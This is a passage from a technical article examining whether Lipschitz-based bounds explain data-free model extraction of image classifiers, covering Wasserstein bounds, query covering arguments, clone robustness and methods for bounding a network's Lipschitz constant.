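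Shen and colleagues had already proved a special case in 2017 for domain adaptation, where a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another. Their lemma covers two K-Lipschitz functions with values between 0 and 1, uses the absolute difference as the loss, and gives the bound $2KW_1$. This is the theorem in *MISLEADER* with ρ = 1 and a single output. Instead of a transport map, their proof uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, by which $W_1$ equals the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages over the two distributions. Since the loss $h$ is 2K-Lipschitz, its averages differ by at most $2KW_1$.

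Shen and colleagues also defend the assumption by arguing that linear layers and common activation functions are Lipschitz, and that regularisation keeps the weights small, so K "will not be too large". The first point is right, but it shows only that K is finite. The claim that K will be small is an expectation about training, and they don't support it with any measurement of K. It looks doubtful given the ordinary ResNet-56 in the previous section, whose logits have a Lipschitz constant of at least 103.

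### Which losses and outputs satisfy the conditions

The $\ell_1$ distance between two outputs satisfies the loss condition with ρ = 1, by the triangle inequality. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and cross-entropy, two standard losses for comparing probabilities, don't satisfy it for any ρ. Miura and colleagues write out the slope of the KL loss at an image $x$:

$$\nabla_x \ell_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_j\Big(1+\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}\Big)\nabla_x p_j-\frac{p_j}{q_j}\,\nabla_x q_j ,$$

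where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the target's and the clone's probabilities for class $j$. If the target gives a class probability 0.5 and the clone gives it 0.001, the factor in front of the clone's slope is 500. It grows without limit as the clone's probability approaches zero, and cross-entropy has the same factor.

KL divergence satisfies the condition with ρ = 1/ε if every probability is kept above some floor ε, for instance by mixing each prediction with a little of the uniform distribution. A floor of 0.001 gives ρ = 1,000, which makes the bound a thousand times weaker than for the $\ell_1$ loss with the same L and $W_1$.

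Another repair is to compare logits. Truong and colleagues do this in their attack for a different reason: they expect the gradients of the KL loss to vanish as the clone approaches the target, which would leave the generator with little to learn from. They reconstruct the target's logits from the logarithms of its probabilities and use the $\ell_1$ distance between the two models' logits as the loss. This loss has ρ = 1 as a function of the logits, but it isn't Lipschitz as a function of the probabilities, because its slope contains the factors $1/p_j$ and $1/q_j$. Using ρ = 1 therefore requires L to be the Lipschitz constant of the logits, which can be much larger than that of the probabilities.

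The Lipschitz constant also depends on the norms used. Cheng and colleagues measure differences between outputs in $\ell_1$ but don't name a norm for images. If a measurement gives a constant $L_2$ using $\ell_2$ for both images and outputs, the constant needed in the theorem is at most $\sqrt K L_2$, because $\|a\|_1\le\sqrt K\,\|a\|_2$ for $K$ scores. $W_1$ must then be computed with the $\ell_2$ distance between images, on the same pixel scale as the measurement.

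The conversion is better for probabilities. When the logits change by a small vector $v$, softmax changes probability $s_i$ by about $s_i(v_i-\bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the probability-weighted average of $v$. The absolute values of these changes sum to at most the weighted standard deviation of $v$, which is at most half the range of $v$. Since the range is at most $\sqrt2\,\|v\|_2$, softmax has Lipschitz constant $1/\sqrt2$ from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_1$ for any number of classes. If both models' logits have $\ell_2$ constant $L_2$, the bound for their probabilities is $\sqrt2\,\rho L_2W_1$.

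Extraction still works when a service returns only labels, even though labels alone don't satisfy the Lipschitz condition. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) trained CIFAR-10 clones from labels with a budget of about 8 million queries. The clones were about as accurate as those from earlier attacks that received probabilities. The theorem can still apply to the target's scores, but because these are hidden, the attacker can't measure the loss on generated images.

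A defender can also break the assumption on purpose. *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa et al., 2021) describes a defense that answers different queries with different members of an ensemble. The members disagree on images unlike the training data, so on such images the answers change abruptly between nearby queries. The defense reduced clone accuracy by up to 39.7%. By contrast, an ensemble that always returns the average of its L-Lipschitz members is itself L-Lipschitz.

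### A large distance does not make copying hard

The theorem gives an upper limit on the gap between two losses. A larger $W_1$ raises that limit but doesn't force the gap to grow, so the theorem doesn't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that a larger $W_1$ makes a target harder to copy.

A perfect clone shows that a large distance between the distributions doesn't imply a large gap. If $f_s=f_t$, the loss is zero at every image, so $R_P=R_Q=0$ and the gap is zero. Suppose that all real CIFAR-sized images are completely black and all generated ones are completely white. Then $W_1$ is 55.4 in $\ell_2$, and with ρ = L = 1 the bound is about 111, although the perfect clone's gap is still zero.

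The bound is so loose here because it treats the two models as unrelated. For the $\ell_1$ loss, $h(x)=\|f_t(x)-f_s(x)\|_1$, and a tighter bound is

$$|R_P-R_Q|\;\le\;L_{\Delta}\,W_1(P,Q),$$

where $L_\Delta$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference $f_t-f_s$. It can be as large as 2L if the two models' scores change in opposite directions, but it shrinks if the clone has learned the target's slopes as well as its scores, and it is zero for a perfect clone. An attacker usually can't see the target's slopes. Miura and colleagues study services that return them as explanations of their predictions, and there the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. The attack uses the slopes to train the generator and doesn't bound $L_\Delta$.

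The gap also doesn't measure the clone's quality, since a clone that is equally bad on real and generated images has a gap of zero. The gap can even favour the attacker, because the generator is trained to produce images on which the models disagree. If it always produced the images with the greatest disagreement, no real image could have a higher loss, and $R_P\le R_Q$ would hold at any $W_1$, without any Lipschitz assumption. Actual generators fall short of this, but their images don't have to resemble real ones to be useful to an attacker.

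Some experiments suggest that distant queries make a clone less accurate. Truong and colleagues tried to copy a CIFAR-10 target that was 95.5% accurate, using existing datasets as queries. The clone reached 93.5% with CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from the same source, but at most 66.6% with SVHN's house numbers and 37.2% with MNIST's handwritten digits. They also queried the target with blends $(1-\lambda)x_t+\lambda x_s$ of each CIFAR-10 image $x_t$ and an image $x_s$ from another dataset, and the clone's accuracy fell as $\lambda$ grew. Pairing each blend with its original $x_t$ shows that $W_1$ is at most $\lambda$ times the average distance between $x_t$ and $x_s$, so a small $\lambda$ guarantees a small $W_1$.

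With an SVHN target, by contrast, clones trained on random inputs reached over 84% accuracy on real house numbers. Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits is an easier task, and that a network can learn its underlying features even from random inputs. How much distance matters therefore depends on the target, and $W_1$ alone can't show whether extraction will fail.

The defence in *MISLEADER*, an ensemble of distilled models, made copying harder in practice. On CIFAR-10, a clone with the ResNet18_8x architecture reached 87.36% accuracy against an undefended target and 40.70% against the defended one. These accuracies are evidence that the defence works, but not that the theorem explains why, because they don't measure L, ρ or $W_1$. Testing that explanation would require measuring all three with and without the defence.

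What the theorem does support is a guarantee for the attacker:

$$R_P\;\le\;R_Q+2\rho L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

If the clone's loss on generated images is low and $2\rho LW_1$ is small, its loss on real images is low too. This favours generators that stay close to natural images. Sanyal and colleagues, for example, train theirs to resemble unrelated "proxy" images. When those aren't available, they use drawings of random shapes. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that an attack using such a dataset is not truly data-free.

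A low loss on real images also limits how often the clone's label differs from the target's. If the target's top class leads by a margin of $m$ and the clone ranks another class first, the $\ell_1$ distance between their outputs is at least $m$. The share of real images that have a margin of at least $m$ and different labels is therefore at most $R_P/m$. If the average distance is 0.1, at most 20% of real images can have both a margin of at least 0.5 and different labels.

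Clones can differ even when their fidelity to the target is high. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) found that clones with similar fidelity to the same target could differ substantially in other ways, including fairness between groups.

### Other ways to analyse the attack

The gap between the two losses can be bounded without assuming that the models are Lipschitz. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) proves that, for losses between 0 and $M$, the gap is at most $M$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of images. If the generator never produces an exact copy of a real image, this distance is 1 and the bound is $M$, which holds trivially. The Lipschitz assumption can give a smaller bound when the generated images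 are close but not identical to real ones. For the $\ell_1$ loss on probabilities, where $M=2$ and $\rho=1$, the bound from $W_1$ is smaller than the trivial one only if $LW_1$ is below 1.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) reports that distribution-shift guarantees based on a model's Lipschitz constant become loose as the model grows more complex. It proposes a guarantee that needs only the mean and variance of the loss on the original distribution. But this guarantee depends on the Hellinger distance between the original and shifted distributions, which, like total variation, is at its maximum whenever the two don't overlap.

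Another approach counts queries. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) assumes an active-learning algorithm that chooses its own queries and can learn any function in a given class from a known number of them. It concludes that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an attacker can copy a target in that class with error at most ε, even if some answers are wrong. The theorem contains no Lipschitz constant, but using it requires knowing how many queries the class needs. Sanyal and colleagues, who cite similar theory, found their query budget by experiment.

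A claim that copying is hard needs a lower bound on the clone's error. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, give one for a particular attacker, whose clone predicts by averaging the target's answers at the $k$ nearest queries. The target can be any Lipschitz function on inputs with $d$ values between 0 and 1, and the defender adds independent random noise to each answer. For the hardest such target, the clone's expected squared error after $n$ queries falls no faster than

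$$n^{-2/(d+2)} ,$$

up to a constant factor, even with the best choice of $k$. Halving the error therefore takes $2^{(d+2)/2}$ times as many queries. That is 64 times as many for ten inputs, and about $10^{463}$ times as many for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image.

Dissanayake and Dutta found in experiments that small networks with larger estimated Lipschitz constants were harder to copy. However, they varied the constant by changing the strength of regularisation, which also changes the function a network learns. Neither result shows that ordinary image classifiers are hard to copy. Truong and colleagues needed only 20 million queries for CIFAR-10, so the classifier they copied must be far easier to learn than the hardest Lipschitz function on the same images.

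## What does it prove about a clone that matches the target at queried points?

The Wasserstein bound concerns the average disagreement between clone and target over distributions of images. An attacker also knows the target's answer for each image submitted. If the clone reproduces those answers, the Lipschitz assumption limits how much the two models can differ between the queried images.

### The matching-point inequality

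Suppose the target $f_t$ and the clone $f_s$ give the same scores at a queried image $w$. For any other image $x$, insert the shared value at $w$ and apply the triangle inequality:

$$\begin{aligned}
\|f_s(x)-f_t(x)\| &\le \|f_s(x)-f_s(w)\|+\|f_t(w)-f_t(x)\|\\
&\le (L_s+L_t)\,\|x-w\| .
\end{aligned}$$

The constants add because the two models' scores may change in opposite directions. With a single pixel and a single score, if the target's score rises at rate $L_t$ and the clone's falls at rate $L_s$, the gap between them equals the bound. If the scores at $w$ agree only to within η, the bound grows by η.

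The margin certificate gives a simpler result for labels. Suppose both models predict the same class at $w$. The target's label does not change within its certified radius $r_t(w)$, and the clone's does not change within its own radius $r_s(w)$, so the labels agree everywhere within the smaller radius. Only the labels at $w$ have to match, so the argument also covers services that return only labels. The attacker has the clone's weights and can compute a valid $r_s(w)$, but the target's radius depends on a margin and a Lipschitz constant that the service may hide.

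If both models have Lipschitz constant L and a margin of 4 at a queried point $w$, the radii are the same as in the earlier example. The two models' labels are guaranteed to match within 2.83 of $w$ when L = 1, but only within 0.028 when L = 100.

### Reconstruction from counterfactual explanations

Dissanayake and Dutta use the inequality to analyse services that explain their decisions with counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a nearby input that would have received the other label. For a rejected loan application, it might be the same application with a slightly higher income. If the service returns the closest such input, that input lies on the target's decision boundary, where a two-class model gives a probability of 0.5. The attacker therefore learns a label at the submitted point and a probability at a second point.

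Their Theorem 3.10 divides the input cube $[0,1]^d$ into small cubic cells with side ε. Let $k$ be the number of cells that the boundary passes through. For each of these cells, consider the part of the input space whose counterfactuals land in it, and let $v^*$ be the smallest volume of any such part. After $n$ uniformly random queries, the chance that a particular boundary cell has received no counterfactual is at most $(1-v^*)^n$. Adding these chances over all $k$ cells shows that every boundary cell contains a counterfactual with probability at least

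$$1-k\,(1-v^*)^n .$$

Two points in the same cell are at most $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ apart. If the clone matches the target's probability at every counterfactual, the matching-point inequality gives

$$|f_s(x)-f_t(x)|\;\le\;\sqrt d\,(L_s+L_t)\,\varepsilon$$

for every $x$ in a boundary cell, with at least that probability. Take two features, cells of side 0.1, and a boundary that crosses ten cells, each receiving counterfactuals from 5% of the input space. After 100 queries, all ten cells contain a counterfactual with probability at least 94%. With both constants equal to 1, the models' probabilities then differ by at most 0.28 in those cells.

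Corollary 3.11 does not rely on the grid or the randomness. It shows that if every point of the target's boundary lies within δ of some counterfactual, the models' outputs differ by at most $(L_s+L_t)\delta$ on that boundary.

Both results assume only local Lipschitz continuity. This is a problem because a local constant may hold only on a neighbourhood smaller than the distance from $x$ to the nearest counterfactual. For example, suppose a one-feature target has probability 0.5 from 0 to 0.04, climbs to 0.9 by 0.06, and stays there, while the clone gives 0.5 everywhere. The models match at $w=0$, and neither changes within 0.04 of $w$ or of $x=0.1$. A bound using those local constants would be zero, yet the models differ by 0.4 at $x$. The target's constant on the whole interval is 20, which gives a valid bound of 2, but this is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by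 more than 1.

The constants must therefore hold on a region containing both $x$ and $w$. The largest slope within each cell is enough for the theorem, because a cell is convex. Dissanayake and Dutta remark that the models are affine within boundary cells, but their stated assumption concerns only the shape of the target's boundary, so the clone could still bend sharply inside a cell.

Close probabilities at the target's boundary don't guarantee high fidelity either. A clone that gives 0.5 to every input matches the target at all the counterfactuals and has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The paper counts 0.5 as acceptance, so this clone accepts everyone. The actual attack avoids this by also training on the labels of the submitted points. Its loss also relaxes the theorem's matching condition by not penalising a clone whose probability at a counterfactual is above 0.5.

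The guarantee requires far more queries as the number of features grows. The target's probability is 0.5 on its boundary, and no probability can differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5, so the bound is informative there only when it is below 0.5. With $d=3{,}072$ and both constants equal to 1, the cells need sides of at most 0.0045, or about one grey level. Even a flat boundary parallel to one side of the cube crosses more than $10^{7200}$ such cells, and each query supplies at most one counterfactual. But Dissanayake and Dutta also prove that a single counterfactual is enough to reconstruct a linear model, because the line from the query to its closest counterfactual is perpendicular to the boundary and so determines the whole boundary. The cell count is so large because a guarantee based only on the Lipschitz assumption does not use the fact that the boundary is flat.

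Their experiments on tables of personal and financial data also needed far fewer queries than the grid argument requires. A flat boundary in ten dimensions crosses a billion grid cells of side 0.1, but on a home-credit dataset with ten features, 400 queries produced clones with an average fidelity of 96% on test data when the attacker knew the target's architecture.

### How many queries would a guarantee need?

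For a general image classifier, the attacker has no counterfactuals and has to place queries so that every image is close to one of them. Volume gives a lower limit on how many this takes. A Euclidean ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions has volume

$$V_d(r)=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\,r^d ,$$

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The unit cube has volume 1, so covering it takes at least $1/V_d(r)$ balls. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image and a radius of 1, this is more than $10^{3465}$.

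Actual attacks use vastly fewer queries. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a budget of about 38 million queries for its own attack on CIFAR-10, and 30 million and 20 million for earlier data-free attacks, including the one by Truong and colleagues. No matter how an attacker places 20 million queries, some point of the cube is at least 13.36 away from all of them. The same volume argument gives 13.43 for a single query, so the other queries barely reduce this lower bound on the worst-case distance. If two models that return probabilities have the same constant L, the matching-point bound at a distance of 13.36 is below the trivial limit of √2 only if L is below 0.053.

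Most of the cube consists of noise, though, and an attacker may care only about images that people would actually submit. These might lie near a set of far lower dimension. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimate how many variables are needed to describe common datasets. Their method uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension $m$, the number of images within distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^m$, so the spacing of the nearest neighbours reveals $m$. If $t_1\le\dots\le t_k$ are the distances from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate at that image is

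$$\hat m=\frac{k-1}{\log(t_k/t_1)+\dots+\log(t_k/t_{k-1})}.$$

Pope and colleagues combine the estimates by averaging their reciprocals over the dataset and inverting the result. For CIFAR-10 this gives 13 with three neighbours, 21 with five, 25 with ten and 26 with twenty. The method assumes that images are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods, which may be false. To check the method, they generated dog pictures with a network in which only ten input variables could change, and the estimates were near ten. In a separate experiment with generated pictures of two dog breeds, a classifier needed more training images as the number of underlying variables rose, but the number of pixels made little difference.

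The number of queries depends on the size and curvature of the set as well as its dimension. If the images fill a flat ball of radius 10 in $m$ dimensions, for example, covering it with balls of radius $r$ takes at least $(10/r)^m$ queries. The table below takes $r$ to be the radius within which a query guarantees equal labels, assuming that both models have Lipschitz constant L and a margin of 4 at every query. It gives the minimum number of queries for the lowest and highest CIFAR-10 estimates, and for the whole cube.

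| L | Radius of agreement | 13 dimensions | 26 dimensions | Whole CIFAR cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁰⁷⁸ |
| 10 | 0.283 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ | 10⁵¹⁵⁰ |
| 100 | 0.0283 | 1.3 × 10³³ | 1.8 × 10⁶⁶ | 10⁸²²² |

In low dimension the count has thousands fewer digits, and in 13 dimensions with L = 1 the lower limit is within the budget of a real attack. That budget may still be too small, because balls can't cover the space without overlapping. A standard packing argument shows that about 6 × 10¹¹ balls are enough in this case. For larger constants, even the lower limits are too large for a real attack.

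The table's assumptions favour the attacker in other ways too. Margins shrink to zero at the decision boundary, so no finite set of these balls can cover the images there. The low-dimensional count also depends on the queries lying on the set of natural images. If a query is at distance $h$ from a flat set, its ball of radius $r$ covers only a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{r^2-h^2}$ within the set, and nothing once $h$ exceeds $r$. A data-free generator has no natural images to copy, so many of its queries may be too far from the set to cover any of it. Adversarial perturbations can also push an image off the set, so a cover of natural images wouldn't guarantee that the clone reproduces the target's behaviour on perturbed images.

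A guarantee that relies only on L and distance requires this many queries, but a clone can succeed without such a guarantee. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021), an attacker used images of handwritten digits to query a clothing classifier and obtained a clone with 66.7% accuracy on clothing. Covering can't explain this accuracy, because the digits are far from most of the clothing images.

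### Covering a pool of images

An attacker who has a large pool of unlabelled images can ask for less than a cover of every possible image. It is enough to choose queries $w_1,\dots,w_q$ such that every image in the pool lies within δ of a query. If the clone matches the target at the queries, averaging the matching-point inequality over the $n$ images in the pool gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|f_s(x_i)-f_t(x_i)\|\;\le\;\frac{L_s+L_t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\min_j\|x_i-w_j\|\;\le\;(L_s+L_t)\,\delta .$$

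The attacker can measure every distance in this bound before sending a single query.

Sener and Savarese (2018) prove a related result in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, which is about choosing which images to pay people to label. They call the chosen subset a core-set. Their theorem assumes that the trained network has zero loss on the core-set, and bounds its average loss on the whole pool by

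$$\delta\,(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_\mu MC)+\sqrt{\frac{M^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Here $\lambda_\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the image, $\lambda_\mu$ is that of the true class probabilities, $M$ is the largest possible loss and $C$ is the number of classes. The term with $\lambda_\mu$ and the square root are there because human labels can vary between similar images and are treated as random. A target that always gives the same answer to the same image has no such randomness, so the simpler bound above is enough for extraction.

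The theorem suggests choosing queries so that δ is as small as possible for a given number of them. Finding the best subset is computationally hard, but a greedy method that repeatedly adds the image farthest from all those already chosen comes within a factor of two of the smallest δ. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used this rule as one of the query strategies in their extraction attack *ActiveThief*. Pool-based selection remains common in extraction, and *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble of models to choose the queries.

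*ActiveThief* measures distance between the clone's predicted probabilities, however, and not between pixels. This changes what the cover proves. If the clone's outputs at $x$ and $w$ are within δ, then

$$\|f_s(x)-f_t(x)\|\;\le\;\delta+L_t\,\|x-w\| .$$

The bound no longer includes the clone's Lipschitz constant, but it still includes the pixel distance multiplied by the target's constant. A half-trained clone can produce similar outputs for two images that are far apart in pixels and for which the target's outputs are very different. Selecting queries by the clone's outputs may work well in practice, but the Lipschitz bound doesn't explain why.

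### Does the clone share the target's constant?

Many statements of these bounds use a single L for both models. Suppose instead that only the target's constant is known, and that the clone agrees with it to within η at two images $x$ and $y$. The triangle inequality gives

$$\frac{\|f_s(x)-f_s(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}\;\ge\;\frac{\|f_t(x)-f_t(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}-\frac{2\eta}{\|x-y\|} .$$

The clone's Lipschitz constant is at least as large as its average slope between any two images. If the target's logits differ by 5 between two images 0.05 apart, the target's average slope between them is 100. A clone that agrees with the target to within 0.5 at both images must have an average slope of at least 80 there. An accurate copy of a steep target is therefore steep too, provided that the matched images are close enough together to show the steepness. If the slope of 100 appears only between images 0.005 apart,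 the logits differ by just 0.5, and an error of 0.5 at each image makes the lower bound on the clone's slope negative and therefore useless.

The same argument with the models exchanged shows that the clone's average slope between $x$ and $y$ exceeds the target's by at most $2\eta/\|x-y\|$. This limits the clone only between the matched points. Its Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all pairs of images, and nothing bounds that from above. To see this, take a perfect copy and add a narrow spike around some image $z$ that the attacker never queried:

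$$f_s(x)=f_t(x)+A\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\|x-z\|}{\rho}\Big)\,u ,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1. If ρ is smaller than the distance from $z$ to the nearest query, the clone still matches every answer exactly. The spike has slope $A/\rho$, which can be as large as one likes.

A clone as smooth as the target does always exist. For a single score with constant $L_t$ and exact answers at the queries, the function

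$$g(x)=\min_i\big[f_t(w_i)+L_t\|x-w_i\|\big]$$

matches every answer. Each term in the minimum is $L_t$-Lipschitz, so $g$ is too. At a query $w_i$, no other term can be lower than $f_t(w_i)$, because the target itself cannot rise faster than $L_t$. Kirszbraun's theorem extends this to whole vectors of scores in $\ell_2$. But ordinary training doesn't look for the smoothest function that fits the answers, so an attacker who wants to use the bound has to compute the clone's constant from its weights.

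Experiments with robust targets show how much the choice of queries matters. In *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) queried a CIFAR-10 classifier that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. They used up to 5,000 unaltered photographs as queries and trained a clone on the returned labels. The final clone agreed with the target on 81.6% of test images and classified 74.1% correctly. When AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels, the clone's accuracy fell to 1.9%, which means it misclassified about 97% of the images it had originally got right.

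Li and colleagues then altered the photographs before querying, so that the clone gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes. A clone trained on the target's labels for these images agreed with the target at almost the same rate, 82.3%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.1%. Two clones can thus have nearly equal fidelity and very different robustness. The slope inequality suggests that this happens because ordinary photographs are far apart, so matching the target on them does little to restrict how the clone behaves close to any one of them. Li and colleagues did not measure slopes or margins, so their results are evidence only about the ratio between the two.

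In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) used unaltered photographs as queries and found that clones of adversarially trained targets were about as robust as the targets. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding is compatible with the near-total loss of robustness that Li and colleagues observed. Khaled and colleagues describe their adversarial examples as crafted to fool the target, and such examples may miss weaknesses that only the clone has. Attacking the clone itself would be a harder test.

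### Are smoother targets easier to copy?

The matching-point bound gets tighter as $L_t$ falls, which suggests that smooth targets should be easier to extract. Dissanayake and Dutta's experiment, mentioned earlier, tested this with small networks for tabular data. The targets had hidden layers of 20, 10 and 5 units, and the clones had layers of 20 and 10. They varied the penalty on large weights when training the targets but kept it fixed for the clones. They approximated each target's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the spectral norms of its weight matrices, which gives only an upper bound and often a loose one. For a given number of queries, fidelity tended to fall as this product rose.

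The result fits the theory, but the Lipschitz constant itself can't be the cause. Multiplying the target's logits by ten makes the constant and the product of spectral norms ten times as large without changing the labels or the closest counterfactuals. An attacker who receives only labels and counterfactuals can therefore train exactly the same clone, with the same fidelity.

Something else that changes with the weight penalty must therefore explain the trend. The most likely explanation is the shape of the decision boundary, since a strong penalty favours simple functions that a small network can learn from few examples. The fixed penalty on the clones may also help them match a target trained with a similar penalty. An experiment that varied smoothness while holding the boundary and accuracy fixed would be more informative.

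For image classifiers, the closest evidence comes from adversarial training, which penalises large changes in the output near training images. Khaled and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained targets on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They queried the targets with ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and trained clones of a different architecture on the returned probabilities. With 15,000 queries, the clone of the ordinary target agreed with it on 57.5% of test images, compared with 65.8% for a target trained on strong adversarial examples of size 0.10. With 50,000 queries, most of this advantage disappeared. The figures were 84.8% and 86.3%, and agreement for another adversarially trained target was 84.6%.

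There are reasons to doubt that smoothness produced this advantage. Khaled and colleagues didn't measure any target's Lipschitz constant. They generated the adversarial examples in advance and added them to the training set, whereas the usual method creates new ones against the current network throughout training. Their adversarially trained targets were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. The results for two kinds of adversarial example of size 0.03 are identical to two decimal places at two query budgets, which looks like a copying error.

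Yuan and colleagues show that a robust target can be copied without natural images or probabilities. Their attack generates images, moves them towards the clone's decision boundaries, and queries the target only for labels. Their CIFAR-10 target had 82.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 47.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 77.9% and 39.5% for the clone. When they attacked two targets with the same architecture but trained by other adversarial methods, the clones reached only about 72% on unaltered images. One of these two targets was more robust than the first, so greater robustness didn't reliably make copying easier among robust targets.

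Accuracy is a further complication because it may vary with the target's smoothness. *MER-Inspector* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong positive correlation between a target's accuracy and the fidelity of its clones across 16 architectures and five datasets. It also derives an upper bound on disagreement for very wide networks, whose outputs depend almost linearly on their weights. The bound assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, the initial weights and all the unlabelled training images. It grows with the complexity of what the target learned, measured by how far training had to move the target's outputs in directions that such a network learns slowly. It contains no Lipschitz constant with respect to the image.

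In contrast, *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* reports worse extraction from a more accurate target. It suggests that a less certain target returns more informative probabilities, which show how the relative scores of the classes change from one query to the next. This could also explain some of the advantage that Khaled and colleagues found, because their clones learned from probabilities, which adversarial training changes. Labels alone lack this information, and Li and colleagues report that their attack, using only labels, also reproduces the accuracy of ordinarily trained targets.

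## How are upper bounds on the constant computed?

Robustness certificates and clone bounds both need an upper bound on L. This bound has to come from the network's weights, because the output may change more steeply between an untested pair of images than between any tested pair. The easiest bound to compute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, but it can be far too high. Methods that give tighter bounds have mostly been limited to small networks.

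### Multiplying the constants of the layers

For a network that alternates linear layers $W_1,\dots,W_K$ with activation functions of constant 1, such as ReLU, the rule for combining layers gives

$$L\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2 .$$

The product bound multiplies together the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers. Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm extends it to networks with branches. Working from input to output, AutoLip multiplies the bound on each quantity entering an operation by the operation's largest slope in that quantity, then adds the results. For a residual block that adds its input to the output of a branch with constant $k$, this gives a factor of $1+k$. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, has 16 residual blocks. Even if every branch and shortcut had a constant of 1, the blocks would contribute a factor of $2^{16}=65{,}536$. The true factor may be much smaller,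 because a branch can counteract its shortcut. For example, if the branch computes $-x/2$, the block's constant is 1/2, but AutoLip gives 1.5.

Batch normalisation uses statistics of the current batch during training, but afterwards it applies a fixed scale and shift to each channel:

$$x\;\mapsto\;\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta .$$

Here μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The constant is the largest value of $|\gamma|/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$ in any channel. Merging this scaling with the preceding linear layer before computing a norm can give a tighter bound. For example, if the linear layer multiplies two channels by 10 and 1, and batch normalisation multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, the combined constant is 1, but the product of the separate constants is 10.

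Average pooling over separate 2 × 2 windows has constant 1/2 in $\ell_2$. For max-pooling, Scaman and Virmaux give a constant of 1, but in $\ell_2$ this requires windows that don't overlap. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, takes the maximum over 3 × 3 windows spaced two pixels apart, so one value can be the maximum in four windows. Changing that value by 0.1 can change four outputs by 0.1 each, which is an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.2, so the layer's constant is 2. AlexNet has three such layers, which together multiply the product bound by 8.

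### Spectral norms of convolutions

The matrix of a convolution is usually too large to write out. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, but on a 32 × 32 image its matrix is 65,536 × 65,536.

Power iteration finds the spectral norm without building the matrix. It starts with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $W^{\top}Wv$, rescaled to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and $\|Wv\|_2$ approaches the spectral norm. Scaman and Virmaux observe that $W^{\top}Wv$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(v)-f(0)\|_2^2$, where $f$ is the layer. Standard deep-learning software can therefore run power iteration using automatic differentiation.

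When the image wraps round at its edges (circular padding), a Fourier transform gives the exact norm. The convolution turns a wave of any spatial frequency into a wave of the same frequency and only mixes the channels. Let $K_{a,b}$ be the matrix of filter weights at position $(a,b)$, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. On an $n\times n$ image, the matrix that mixes the channels at frequency $(u,v)$ is

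$$\hat K(u,v)=\sum_{a,b}K_{a,b}\,e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/n}.$$

Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular before and after the convolution, so the spectral norm of the convolution is the largest spectral norm among these $n^2$ matrices. In the example above, 1,024 matrices of size $64 \times 64$ replace the single huge one.

Most image classifiers pad with zeros, however, and the Fourier value may then be too low. For a row of three pixels and a filter that computes twice each pixel minus its two neighbours, the spectral norm is 3 with circular padding and 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41 with zero padding. Adding zeros to the image before wrapping it round gives a valid bound, provided there are enough to stop the filter reaching from one edge to the pixels at the other. In this example, one extra zero turns the row into a ring of four pixels, for which the Fourier method gives 4.

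### Bounds that come out too low

Since $\|Wv\|_2\le\|W\|_2$ for every $v$ of length 1, power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping early leaves an estimate that is slightly too small, and the error in the product grows with the number of layers. For example, if a layer stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and a perpendicular one by 1.9, ten steps from a vector halfway between them give 1.989, which is 0.56% too low. For 50 such layers, the product is 24% too low. An ordinary network's product bound is usually so far above L that the error makes little practical difference, but it matters much more in networks built to keep the product close to L.

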